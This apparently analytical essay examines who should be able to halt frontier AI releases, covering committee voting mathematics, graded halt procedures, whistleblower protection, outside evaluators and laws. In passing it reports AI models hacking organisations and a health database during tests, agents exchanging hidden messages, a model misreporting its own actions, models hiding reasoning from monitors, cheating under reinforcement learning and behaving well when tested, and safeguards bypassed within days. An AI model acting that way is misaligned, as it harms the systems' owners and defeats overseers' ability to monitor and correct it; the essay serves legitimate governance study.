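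Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April because it considered the model too powerful to release widely (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar model. Nine weeks later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

The underlying ability was still there after those nine weeks. Anthropic had added safeguards to restrict it, as a company that crosses a capability threshold is supposed to do. The decision to release was therefore only as good as those safeguards, and researchers at Amazon got past them within three days, which led to the June suspension.

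Restricting such a model also hinders the people who defend computer systems. Alex Stamos, chief product officer of the software security company Corridor, complained that the government's restrictions had made models harder to use for defence, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). The same objection applies to Anthropic's restriction in April. The chosen partners had nine weeks to use the new model to look for flaws, while a small hospital or a volunteer software project outside the group mostly had to wait for others to find them.

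### When nobody stopped

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve releases of OpenAI's most powerful models. Late that year, Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, made the allegation in a June 2024 New York Times article by Kevin Roose. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had. Altman's biographer Keach Hagey reported that OpenAI's independent directors found out about the test only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

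The test was small and no harm from it is publicly known, but the case is serious because the joint board had authority over the release and could not use it. A board can forbid a release only if someone asks for its permission, or if it at least finds out in time.

In 2026, companies often discovered incidents too late. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems earlier in the year, and nobody at the company noticed. It started looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company found the three cases among more than 141,000 test runs.

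Before that, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, after the tests were over. It didn't publish the size of the sample, but a small one would probably have missed all three break-ins. If staff had checked a random 1 per cent of the runs, the chance of seeing at least one would have been 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. With a 10 per cent sample, it would have been 27 per cent. Catching such rare events reliably requires checking every run, as Anthropic's new classifier does for the company's own tests.

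The people affected may find out even later, when it is too late for an objection to stop anything. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health database in June 2026 and that the Australian government learned of it only in September.

### What the companies' own staff think

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt their strongest unreleased models can be safely released to the public. According to Daily Sabah's summary, the report drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a debate over whether the companies should restrict future models to internal use, and even whether they should continue training new ones. Some thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

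Their first worry was reinforcement learning, because a model rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat and get around its restrictions. They also said that the most advanced internal models increasingly hide their reasoning and give explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so had downsides, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face break-in supports this last point because it happened during internal tests.

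A company can also benefit from a model it hasn't released. Axios gave the example of a mathematician at Anthropic who proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with the help of a Claude model the company had not released. A company that cancels a launch but keeps using the model for research loses sales and faces somewhat less public scrutiny, while much of the benefit and danger remains.

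Two dozen people are too few to show how common these doubts are in companies with thousands of employees, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the specific complaints match what the companies themselves have published. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because the model misreported its own actions, and Anthropic's experiment showed what a model can learn when it is rewarded for cheating.

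### The halts that companies announce

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios in September that the company had paused for such reasons before and would probably do so again, according to Kommersant's *Axios* (2026). The public record therefore contains the halts that companies chose to describe, often months later. Anthropic described its February reversal and April freeze in a post on 31 August, when both companies were under pressure to show they could slow down.

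When O'Brien asked Zico Kolter in 2025 whether OpenAI's safety committee had ever halted a release, Kolter cited confidentiality. He later testified in court that there had been two delays, but the public still can't identify either of them. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 can't have been one of them, because it came four months after his testimony.

This selection could distort the record in either direction. A short pause is good publicity for a company that wants to look careful. Nolan notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public while they seemed to compete over which took safety more seriously. But a company may also keep quiet about a halt because explaining it would reveal an embarrassing fault. The announced cases therefore don't show how often companies stop, or how often they should have.

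Five of the nine halts came after a model had already acted on real websites or computer systems outside the company. In the other four (the February reversal, the April freeze, the restriction of Mythos Preview and the cancellation of GPT-6.1), staff acted on test results or warning signs inside the company. This suggests that companies can stop early when they are looking for the right fault.

None of these decisions is known to have delayed a company's next release for long. Anthropic made a model of the same class as Mythos Preview generally available after nine weeks, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 after seven. The companies have shown they will accept delays of that length to fix a problem they think they can fix, but they have not yet had to show publicly what they would do about a problem they could not fix.

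## Should one person be able to halt a release, or should it take a committee?

The choice between one person and a committee affects how often a company stops a safe model and how often it releases a dangerous one. A company can give one officer the power to stop a release and rely on that officer's judgement alone, let any one of several people stop it, or require several of them to agree.

### How the rule changes the errors

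In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of organising reviewers who sometimes misjudge projects: a "hierarchy", where a project needs the approval of two reviewers in turn, and a "polyarchy", where either reviewer can approve it alone. If each reviewer approves a project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p), which is higher unless p is 0 or 1. The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones. In a 1985 draft of the paper, they also note that letting either reviewer veto a project has the same effect as requiring both to approve it.

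Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended this to a committee of n members that accepts a project if at least k of them approve. The chance of acceptance is

P(accept) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. If the committee raises k, it accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones.

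Suppose five reviewers independently examine each model before its release. Each one objects to 5 per cent of safe models and fails to object to 30 per cent of dangerous ones. If any reviewer can veto the release, a safe model goes ahead only when all five approve it, so the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6 per cent. A dangerous model gets through only when all five miss the danger, and the chance of that is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent. Under a majority vote, it takes three objections to stop a release. The false alarm rate falls to 0.12 per cent, but 16.3 per cent of dangerous models get through.

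| Objections needed to stop | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models released | Best of the three rules if a missed danger costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (single veto) | 22.6% | 0.24% | More than 711 times a false alarm |
| Two | 2.3% | 3.1% | Between 16 and 711 times |
| Three (majority) | 0.12% | 16.3% | Less than 16 times |

The last column assumes that 1 per cent of the models are dangerous, so out of 10,000 models, 9,900 are safe and 100 are dangerous. The single veto stops about 2,240 of the safe models and misses hardly any of the dangerous ones, while the majority vote stops 11 safe models and misses 16 dangerous ones. Compared with the majority vote, the veto prevents 16 missed dangers and causes 2,228 extra false alarms. The veto is therefore the better of these two only if a missed danger is more than about 139 times as bad as a false alarm. If 5 per cent of models were dangerous,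 the figure would drop to about 27.

A company could instead stop a release whenever any two reviewers object. When missing a danger is 139 times as bad as a false alarm, this rule is much better than either of the other two, because approvals are evidence too. If exactly one reviewer objects, the other four have examined the model and found nothing wrong, and in this example only about one such model in 700 is dangerous. That is a lower risk than the average model poses before review. If two reviewers object, about one model in 17 is dangerous, and if three object, nearly three in four are.

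The two-objection rule also beats a single officer with the same error rates, who would stop 5 per cent of safe models and release 30 per cent of dangerous ones. A general result from Sah and Stiglitz supports the same conclusion. A committee should require at least a majority of approvals if its members pass bad projects more often than they reject good ones and the expected harm from bad projects is greater than the expected gain from good ones.

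### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a related problem. When several people who want what is best for everyone can each take an action alone, and each acts if it seems beneficial, the person who most overestimates the benefits decides for the whole group. One example is the Australian landowner Thomas Austin, who released a few European rabbits in 1859 although many others could have done so and had not.

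Bostrom and colleagues note that a veto creates the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic person decides. In their model, each person's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error. If the true benefit of a release equals one standard deviation of that error, each person has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the release harmful. If any one of five people can block it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58 per cent.

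"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests that people share their evidence before deciding, or hold a majority vote and respect the result. They can also correct for the curse privately. A person with a veto affects the outcome only when everyone else approves, so they should ask how dangerous the model probably is given that all the others would let it through. In one of the paper's examples, where people can act alone rather than block, the apparent benefit needed to justify acting rises from 0.54 units with two such people to 1 unit with four. Similarly, reviewers with vetoes should become more reluctant to object as their number grows.

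This is good advice when reviewers have all seen the same evidence and judge it equally well, but it could do harm in a safety review. Suppose each of the five reviewers covers a different danger, such as biology or hacking, and each dangerous model has a fault in only one of those areas. The hacking expert's approval is then no evidence about the biological risk. With the same error rates, a majority vote would miss about 99 per cent of the dangers, because the one expert who found the problem would almost always be outvoted. If any one reviewer could veto the release, the panel would miss about a quarter. Specialists should therefore have a veto within their own field, as the stations in a rocket launch poll do, while a vote suits questions that all the reviewers have examined.

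Another objection is that, historically, many people who acted alone turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues admit this and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access to them presumably would not have. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, makes this objection its main argument. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and suggest that acting alone may have done good in the past because other pressures made people too reluctant to do it.

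Those other pressures are strong in the organisations that need a stop. Engineers at NASA and on the Deepwater Horizon had doubts but did not press them. If the five reviewers keep quiet about half of their objections, each misses 65 per cent of the dangers. A majority vote then misses 76 per cent, and a single veto misses about 12 per cent. The veto becomes the better rule when a missed danger is more than about 18 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 139 times. A company whose staff are afraid to speak should therefore require fewer objections to stop a release than one whose staff speak freely.

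### Reviewers who miss the same things

The calculations so far treat each reviewer's mistakes as independent. If they were, a company could reduce both kinds of error by adding reviewers. If objections from any three of ten reviewers were enough to stop a release, the group would raise false alarms on 1.2 per cent of safe models and miss only 0.16 per cent of dangerous ones.

But reviewers in the same company read the same test reports and often have similar training and outlooks. Suppose one dangerous model in ten has a fault that no reviewer can detect, perhaps because the model recognises tests and behaves well in them. Suppose also that each reviewer independently misses 22 per cent of the other dangerous models. Each reviewer then still misses 30 per cent of dangerous models overall.

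| Arrangement | False alarms | Missed dangers, independent mistakes | Missed dangers, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Five, one objection stops | 22.6% | 0.24% | 10.0% |
| Five, two objections stop | 2.3% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| Five, majority vote | 0.12% | 16.3% | 16.9% |
| Ten, three objections stop | 1.2% | 0.16% | 10.0% |

With the shared blind spot, the single veto misses about 40 times as many dangers as before and raises just as many false alarms. It now beats the majority vote only if a missed danger is more than about 326 times as bad as a false alarm. The two-objection rule misses only slightly more dangers than the single veto and raises a tenth as many false alarms. Adding reviewers can't bring missed dangers below 10 per cent unless at least one reviewer can see what the others can't.

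A company therefore gains more by adding a reviewer who uses different methods than by adding another who reads the same reports. That reviewer might run separate tests, or look at how the model was trained rather than how it behaves. It also helps if reviewers write down their verdicts before discussing them, because a confident first speaker can sway the rest. Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update that made the model too flattering, staff who talked to the model noticed something that the automated tests and the user trial had missed. If each of these three checks had counted as one vote, the result would have been two to one in favor of launching.

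### Arguments about individual stops

The most practical argument for letting testers stop a model themselves is that a worry passed through two managers and a summary may end up as a line about "some remaining uncertainty". But people close to the work can also judge badly, as OpenAI's response to the alert of 27 June 2026 showed. Together, these points are a reason to let testers start a halt but not decide how long it lasts.

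Committees can also make it hard to find out who was responsible. If nine people approve a dangerous release, each can say that the others seemed satisfied. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every important decision to have a named owner, and a written record made beforehand of who challenged it and how the owner replied. If the owner overrode a warning, the public would learn the owner's name. One person could then take the blame for a whole company's failure. To prevent this, Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence available, not whether it turned out well. A committee could adopt most of this by publishing how each member voted.

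Speed is another argument for letting one person order a stop. A committee needs hours or days to meet. That is fast enough for a planned launch but not for agents that have reached the internet, so whoever is on duty has to be able to stop them.

Letting one person halt a release also invites abuse. An employee might block a rival team's model, or a spy might delay a whole company. Someone could also sincerely object to every release. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that Mikita Balesni, while a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. A person with that view might reasonably think that no frontier model should be released, and the example's false alarm rate of 5 per cent would then be far too low. A company can limit the problem by requiring a reason specific to the model and by refusing a second halt on the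 same evidence. In other industries, however, people have more often used their right to stop too little, as Ford's workers did with the cord.

If only one officer can stop a release, everyone who wants it knows whom to persuade. Robert Lund of Morton Thiokol recommended against launching Challenger, then changed his mind the same evening. This risk is a good argument against relying on a single officer, but not against giving several people a veto each. With five reviewers, managers who want a release must persuade all five if each has a veto, but only three if a majority decides.

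The last objection is about legitimacy, since nobody elected a test engineer to decide whether millions of people may use a product. The chief executive is also unelected, and usually has much more money at stake. A release also exposes outsiders to a risk they haven't accepted, while a short halt mostly leaves them where they were. It therefore seems fair to require less authority for a one-day halt than for a release. But a six-month halt can deprive people of something valuable, and an engineer alone has a weak claim to impose that.

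### A halt that needs more support as it lasts longer

Most of these objections lose much of their force if the halt is brief. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposed a graded procedure on this principle. The report imagines that the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all kinds of thinking. The procedure for an emergency during training has four steps:

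1. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, can order an immediate halt if they suspect an extreme and imminent danger.
2. One designated contact carries out the order. Senior staff take turns in this post, and whoever holds it stays away from the model so that the model cannot talk them out of acting.
3. Within about an hour, the person who ordered the halt explains it in writing to the teams responsible for compliance and for monitoring risk.
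4. If those teams find the threat credible, they refer it within several more hours to the project's board and a senior government official. The board decides whether to extend the halt or resume.

To resume, the technical team must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead would not pose an intolerable risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for decisions that the board can easily reverse and supermajorities for serious ones, including a restart after a pause. On a board of five, requiring a four-fifths majority would let any two members keep the model on hold, which is the two-objection rule that performed well over a wide range of costs in the first table.

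The procedure also fits the earlier numbers. Suppose a missed danger is ten times as harmful as a needless three-month delay. By the first table, a three-month halt should then need a majority. A needless one-day delay does roughly a ninetieth as much harm, so the missed danger is about 900 times as harmful as that delay, and a single objection is enough to justify a one-day halt. This holds only if someone can find out within a day whether the objection was right.

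A board that reviews holds can also make mistakes. Suppose any of the five reviewers can start a hold, and the board then wrongly extends the hold on 10 per cent of the safe models it examines and wrongly clears 2 per cent of the dangerous ones. Adding the board cuts long false alarms from 22.6 per cent to 2.3 per cent of safe models, but raises missed dangers from 0.24 per cent to 2.2 per cent of dangerous models. Reviewers would have correctly stopped about nine in ten of those missed models before the board cleared them.

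Hastings-Woodhouse takes sabotage seriously and considers a weaker version, in which staff could only request a halt and the compliance team would have to answer quickly. Whether that is safe depends on how fast a danger can grow. The report mentions a speculative scenario in which an AI system improves itself far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. It concludes that the most cautious policy gives everyone immediate authority to call a halt, and limits the damage from sabotage by requiring senior approval for any halt longer than an hour.

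A company would need to work out some details before adopting this. An hour is very little time to explain an unfamiliar fault, given that OpenAI took 55 days to understand what its agents had been doing. The report also doesn't fully settle what happens if the board is divided. A longer pause needs more senior approval, which suggests that the halt ends unless someone extends it, but a restart needs a safety case and a supermajority, which suggests that the halt continues. A company would have to choose one as the default. Relying on a single contact is also a weakness, because a halt at three in the morning depends on that person answering.

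Unlike companies, the imagined project also has no domestic competitors, so its board can extend a pause without losing customers to them.

For a release, the periods could be longer. A company might let any reviewer delay a launch for a day or two, let two reviewers together delay it for a week, and leave anything longer to a board committee. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends checkpoints, for example before training begins, before staff start using the model, and before it gains access to new systems. Work stops at each checkpoint unless the board votes to continue, so nobody has to find the courage to interrupt it.

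### Who has to prove what

William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI working on how to control systems more capable than people, and resigned after losing trust in its leaders. *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders's essay on decisions that carry some risk of disaster, focuses more on what anyone must show before going ahead than on who can stop. Saunders argues that the decision should rest on authority as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow, and that at least some of the people involved should have no conflict of interest. In Saunders's view, nobody should impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence that the benefits outweigh it, and independent reviewers should check that evidence.

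As a rough guide to what "overwhelming" means, Saunders says that benefits 1.1 times the costs would not be enough, because the estimates could easily be wrong by more than that. Benefits ten times the costs might be, if the people making the estimates were confident that they weren't wrong by a factor of ten. Saunders ranks a mathematical proof of safety as the best evidence, though it is out of reach. Extensive testing that fails to find a danger ranks somewhere in the middle, and "vibes" rank last. A company that found a dangerous behaviour and trained away only that behaviour, without understanding it, would not meet the standard for catastrophic risks.

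These principles make the lone objector's task easier, because whoever wants to go ahead would bear the burden of proof that defeated Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch. But Wildavsky's objection to "trial without error" applies here, since the science needed to show that a frontier model is safe doesn't yet exist. Saunders accepts that companies may have to weigh benefits against risks instead of proving that the risk is acceptably small. But a company's own staff would then estimate the benefits, and they could easily produce a factor of ten. The requirement for independent review therefore matters more than the exact ratio.

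The first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not rule out releasing a model at the Critical level. When a senior executive suggested that the company might sometimes want to release such a model, Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to, and OpenAI made one. Saunders was still uneasy that the chief executive could overrule the safety advisers. Saunders advises that leaving is the safest default for people who see bad decisions going uncorrected and can't uphold their own principles. This may be right for the individual, but if they all leave, the company loses the people most likely to object. According to Saunders, many or all of the people who had argued for the commitment on Critical models later left OpenAI.

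### Protecting the person who objects

Few people will halt a release if doing so may end their career. Saunders describes how OpenAI once threatened departing employees with the loss of vested shares, worth millions of dollars to some, if they criticised the company. A member of the advisory group who objected to a release could have lost their job and then been pressured to sign an agreement not to discuss it. OpenAI has since taken steps to undo those agreements.

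Since January 2026, California's SB-53 has given some legal protection to employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

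The protection has gaps. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, but not reports to the press or an outside evaluator. An engineer in another department may not qualify. In the European Union, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but an employee may fear a release that breaks no law.

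Hastings-Woodhouse found a similar difficulty in US federal law as it stood in 2025. The law protected federal contractors who reported "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". AI researchers disagree about how likely the dangers are and when they might arrive, so an employee may struggle to show that a particular danger is specific. One proposal would protect anybody who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The Supreme Court held in 1980, in *Whirlpool v. Marshall*, that workers may refuse a task if they reasonably fear death or serious injury, but that right does not let them halt a project.

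OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 shows how little outsiders may learn when a company and its critics disagree. Tomek Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning visible to the people who monitor them, and Jasmine Wang had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development. According to a Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their messages to that person to disappear. A week later, the company called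 them to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

Korbak gave a different account in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). OpenAI had said only that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job, and believed the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni thought the company was implying a leak of its intellectual property, and denied it. The three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

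OpenAI responded on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for that. It did not describe the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

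The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Disappearing messages could be a sign of concealment or just a habit of people who care about privacy. A company has good reason to guard its designs, which competitors and foreign governments want. But OpenAI has not answered Korbak's complaint about the lack of written reasons, although it could have given them privately. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with outside evaluators. That had not happened by late October, when METR and Redwood Research published their review of its internal systems, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

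The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI was entirely justified, because nobody outside the investigation can tell which conduct to avoid. The three wrote that dismissals "executed and communicated so abruptly" were chilling the company's open culture, as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. Their letter also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and thezvi considers those rules an important early test. Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. xAI faces a similar complaint from a former engineer, whose lawsuit claims that the company fired him for repeatedly warning about its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says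 He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

A lawsuit can compensate someone years later, but by then the objection can no longer affect the launch. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a faster procedure for its own staff, which Hastings-Woodhouse recommends as a model. An employee who disagrees with a technical decision can take the case to a panel of three, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, and can appeal if the panel rejects it. A surrogate can argue the case so that the employee stays anonymous. Rosenbacke and colleagues would likewise disclose objectors' names only to an outside supervisor, and would choose reviewers whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch.

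Anonymity is harder to keep when only four or five people have the power to object, so they need protection that doesn't depend on it, such as a fixed term and a rule that management can't dismiss them without the agreement of independent directors. Those directors could see confidential evidence that the company won't publish. At OpenAI, for instance, the Safety and Security Committee could examine whether a reviewer had leaked secrets or management just found the reviewer inconvenient.

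## Should a body outside the company be able to halt a release?

Independent directors still learn about a model mostly from the company, and they share responsibility for its business. These problems affect outsiders less, but most outsiders who examine frontier models today can't stop a release. An evaluator tests a model, or watches how a company trains it, and reports the findings. An auditor checks the company's conduct against a standard and certifies whether the company met it, while a supervisor can order the company to stop.

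Suppose an outsider discovers, two days before a launch, that the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. An evaluator would tell management and perhaps publish the finding later. An auditor would record that the company had broken its own policy, probably in a report published after the launch. A supervisor could hold the launch until someone had checked the finding.

### Evaluators and auditors

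In September 2026, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving an outside team, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators are supposed to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and how the finished models behave. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI that month, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei (2026) proposed requiring them by law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

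In May 2026, an evaluator with this access might have understood why OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages, even though OpenAI's staff did not. But the evaluator would still have had to persuade someone at OpenAI to stop the tests.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the comparison leaves out what makes those supervisors effective. The bank doesn't pay them directly, everyone knows what they will do next if the bank ignores a warning, and they can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. As of October, Rosenbacke and colleagues had found no AI company that had named an outsider who could stop anything.

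President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of protection: controls on their models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

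The companies are due to have their internal teams and outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. They will thus choose their auditors before settling the standards for the controls the auditors are meant to check. None of the four layers lets an auditor halt a release. An auditor who finds a serious fault reports it to the company's own board committee.

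### Government testing before release

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their new models before and after release and suggest improvements, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

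In June 2026 an executive order gave a larger role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's secrets. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models have hacking abilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that its section on frontier models authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

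The order makes the NSA an evaluator, but the agency may have more influence in practice. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", but names none of them. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* reports that a White House official told CNBC in July that the government does not approve or reject releases and that companies still decide when and how widely to release a model. Practice may have changed between July and December. Both accounts could also be accurate if officials object and the company then withdraws the model itself, which it might well do after seeing what happened to Fable 5.

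The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), an opinion piece relaying a report by Axios, says that the review framework is classified, so outsiders can't settle whether a body outside the company should be able to halt a release. It also says that the framework limits how far a company's employees can use a model during the 30-day review. That would make it one of the few outside checks that restrict internal deployment too. But the framework exempts open-source models, for which a check beforehand matters most because their release can't be undone.

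A senior NSA official said in August that the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

The government has also asked companies to pause research. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break the encryption that protects online messages and payments. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether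 all three companies paused. In early December, The New York Times reported that the request to OpenAI and Anthropic had come from the NSA.

A good argument for this kind of request is that the NSA knows more than any AI company about which secrets depend on which codes. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it has an interest in who else learns how. It made the request in private, and the public learned of it only when reporters found out.

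### What the law allows

The European Union has the clearest legal power to take a model off the market. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate". Its AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. The Commission needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" before it can request safeguards against a systemic risk, but the clause on withdrawal has no such condition.

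Although the article is worded as a request, a company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. It covers only the European market. Companies don't need the Commission's approval before a launch, so the power is mainly a way to halt a release after launch.

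California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties for violations, but the law gives no official the power to block a release.

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing the bill that December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators to replace the text with one closer to California's. The new version omits the ban and requires companies to publish their safety policies and report incidents within 72 hours.

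The US government stopped Fable 5 under export-control law, which lets it restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this an escalation in the use of such controls (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Export control was an awkward tool for halting a release because the order covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality, but a company that could might have kept serving Americans, however dangerous the model was.

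| Legal basis | Before a launch | After a launch |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No approval needed | The Commission can request withdrawal, backed by fines |
| California's SB 53 | No power to block | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No power to block | Penalties of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| US export-control law | No publicly confirmed use | The government can cut off foreign users, as it did in June 2026 |
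| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary testing, no power to block | No new power |

### A supervisor with a short list of powers

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving outsiders the power to stop a release without waiting for a law. A team would work inside each company with the same access as an employee. The companies would all contribute to one fund, and an independent body would use it to pay the teams, so no company would directly pay the people who scrutinise it.

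A supervisor with a concern would take it to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. If that failed, the supervisor could halt any of three actions on a published list: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of ability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox (a closed test environment). The company could not dismiss the supervisor.

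The list needs work. Its last item could cover much of the companies' ordinary business, because many AI products are agents that operate outside a sandbox. That item also might not have helped in time at OpenAI, which had not given its agents permission to leave their test environments. A supervisor would have needed the power to halt the tests themselves.

For every new generation of models, companies would also publish how long it took to get from the start of training to a model ready for release, and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents were fixed beforehand. Rosenbacke and colleagues want outsiders to notice "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next model before anyone has answered the serious questions about the last one. They don't claim that checking a model must be faster than building it.

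Suppose a company finishes a model every three months and one outside team needs five months to check each one. After two years the company has finished eight models and the team has completed four reviews, with a fifth under way and three models waiting. A second team would clear the queue. But each review would still end two months after the next model was ready, so the company would have to wait for the result or go ahead without it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company publish a rule in advance stating what it must finish before the next step.

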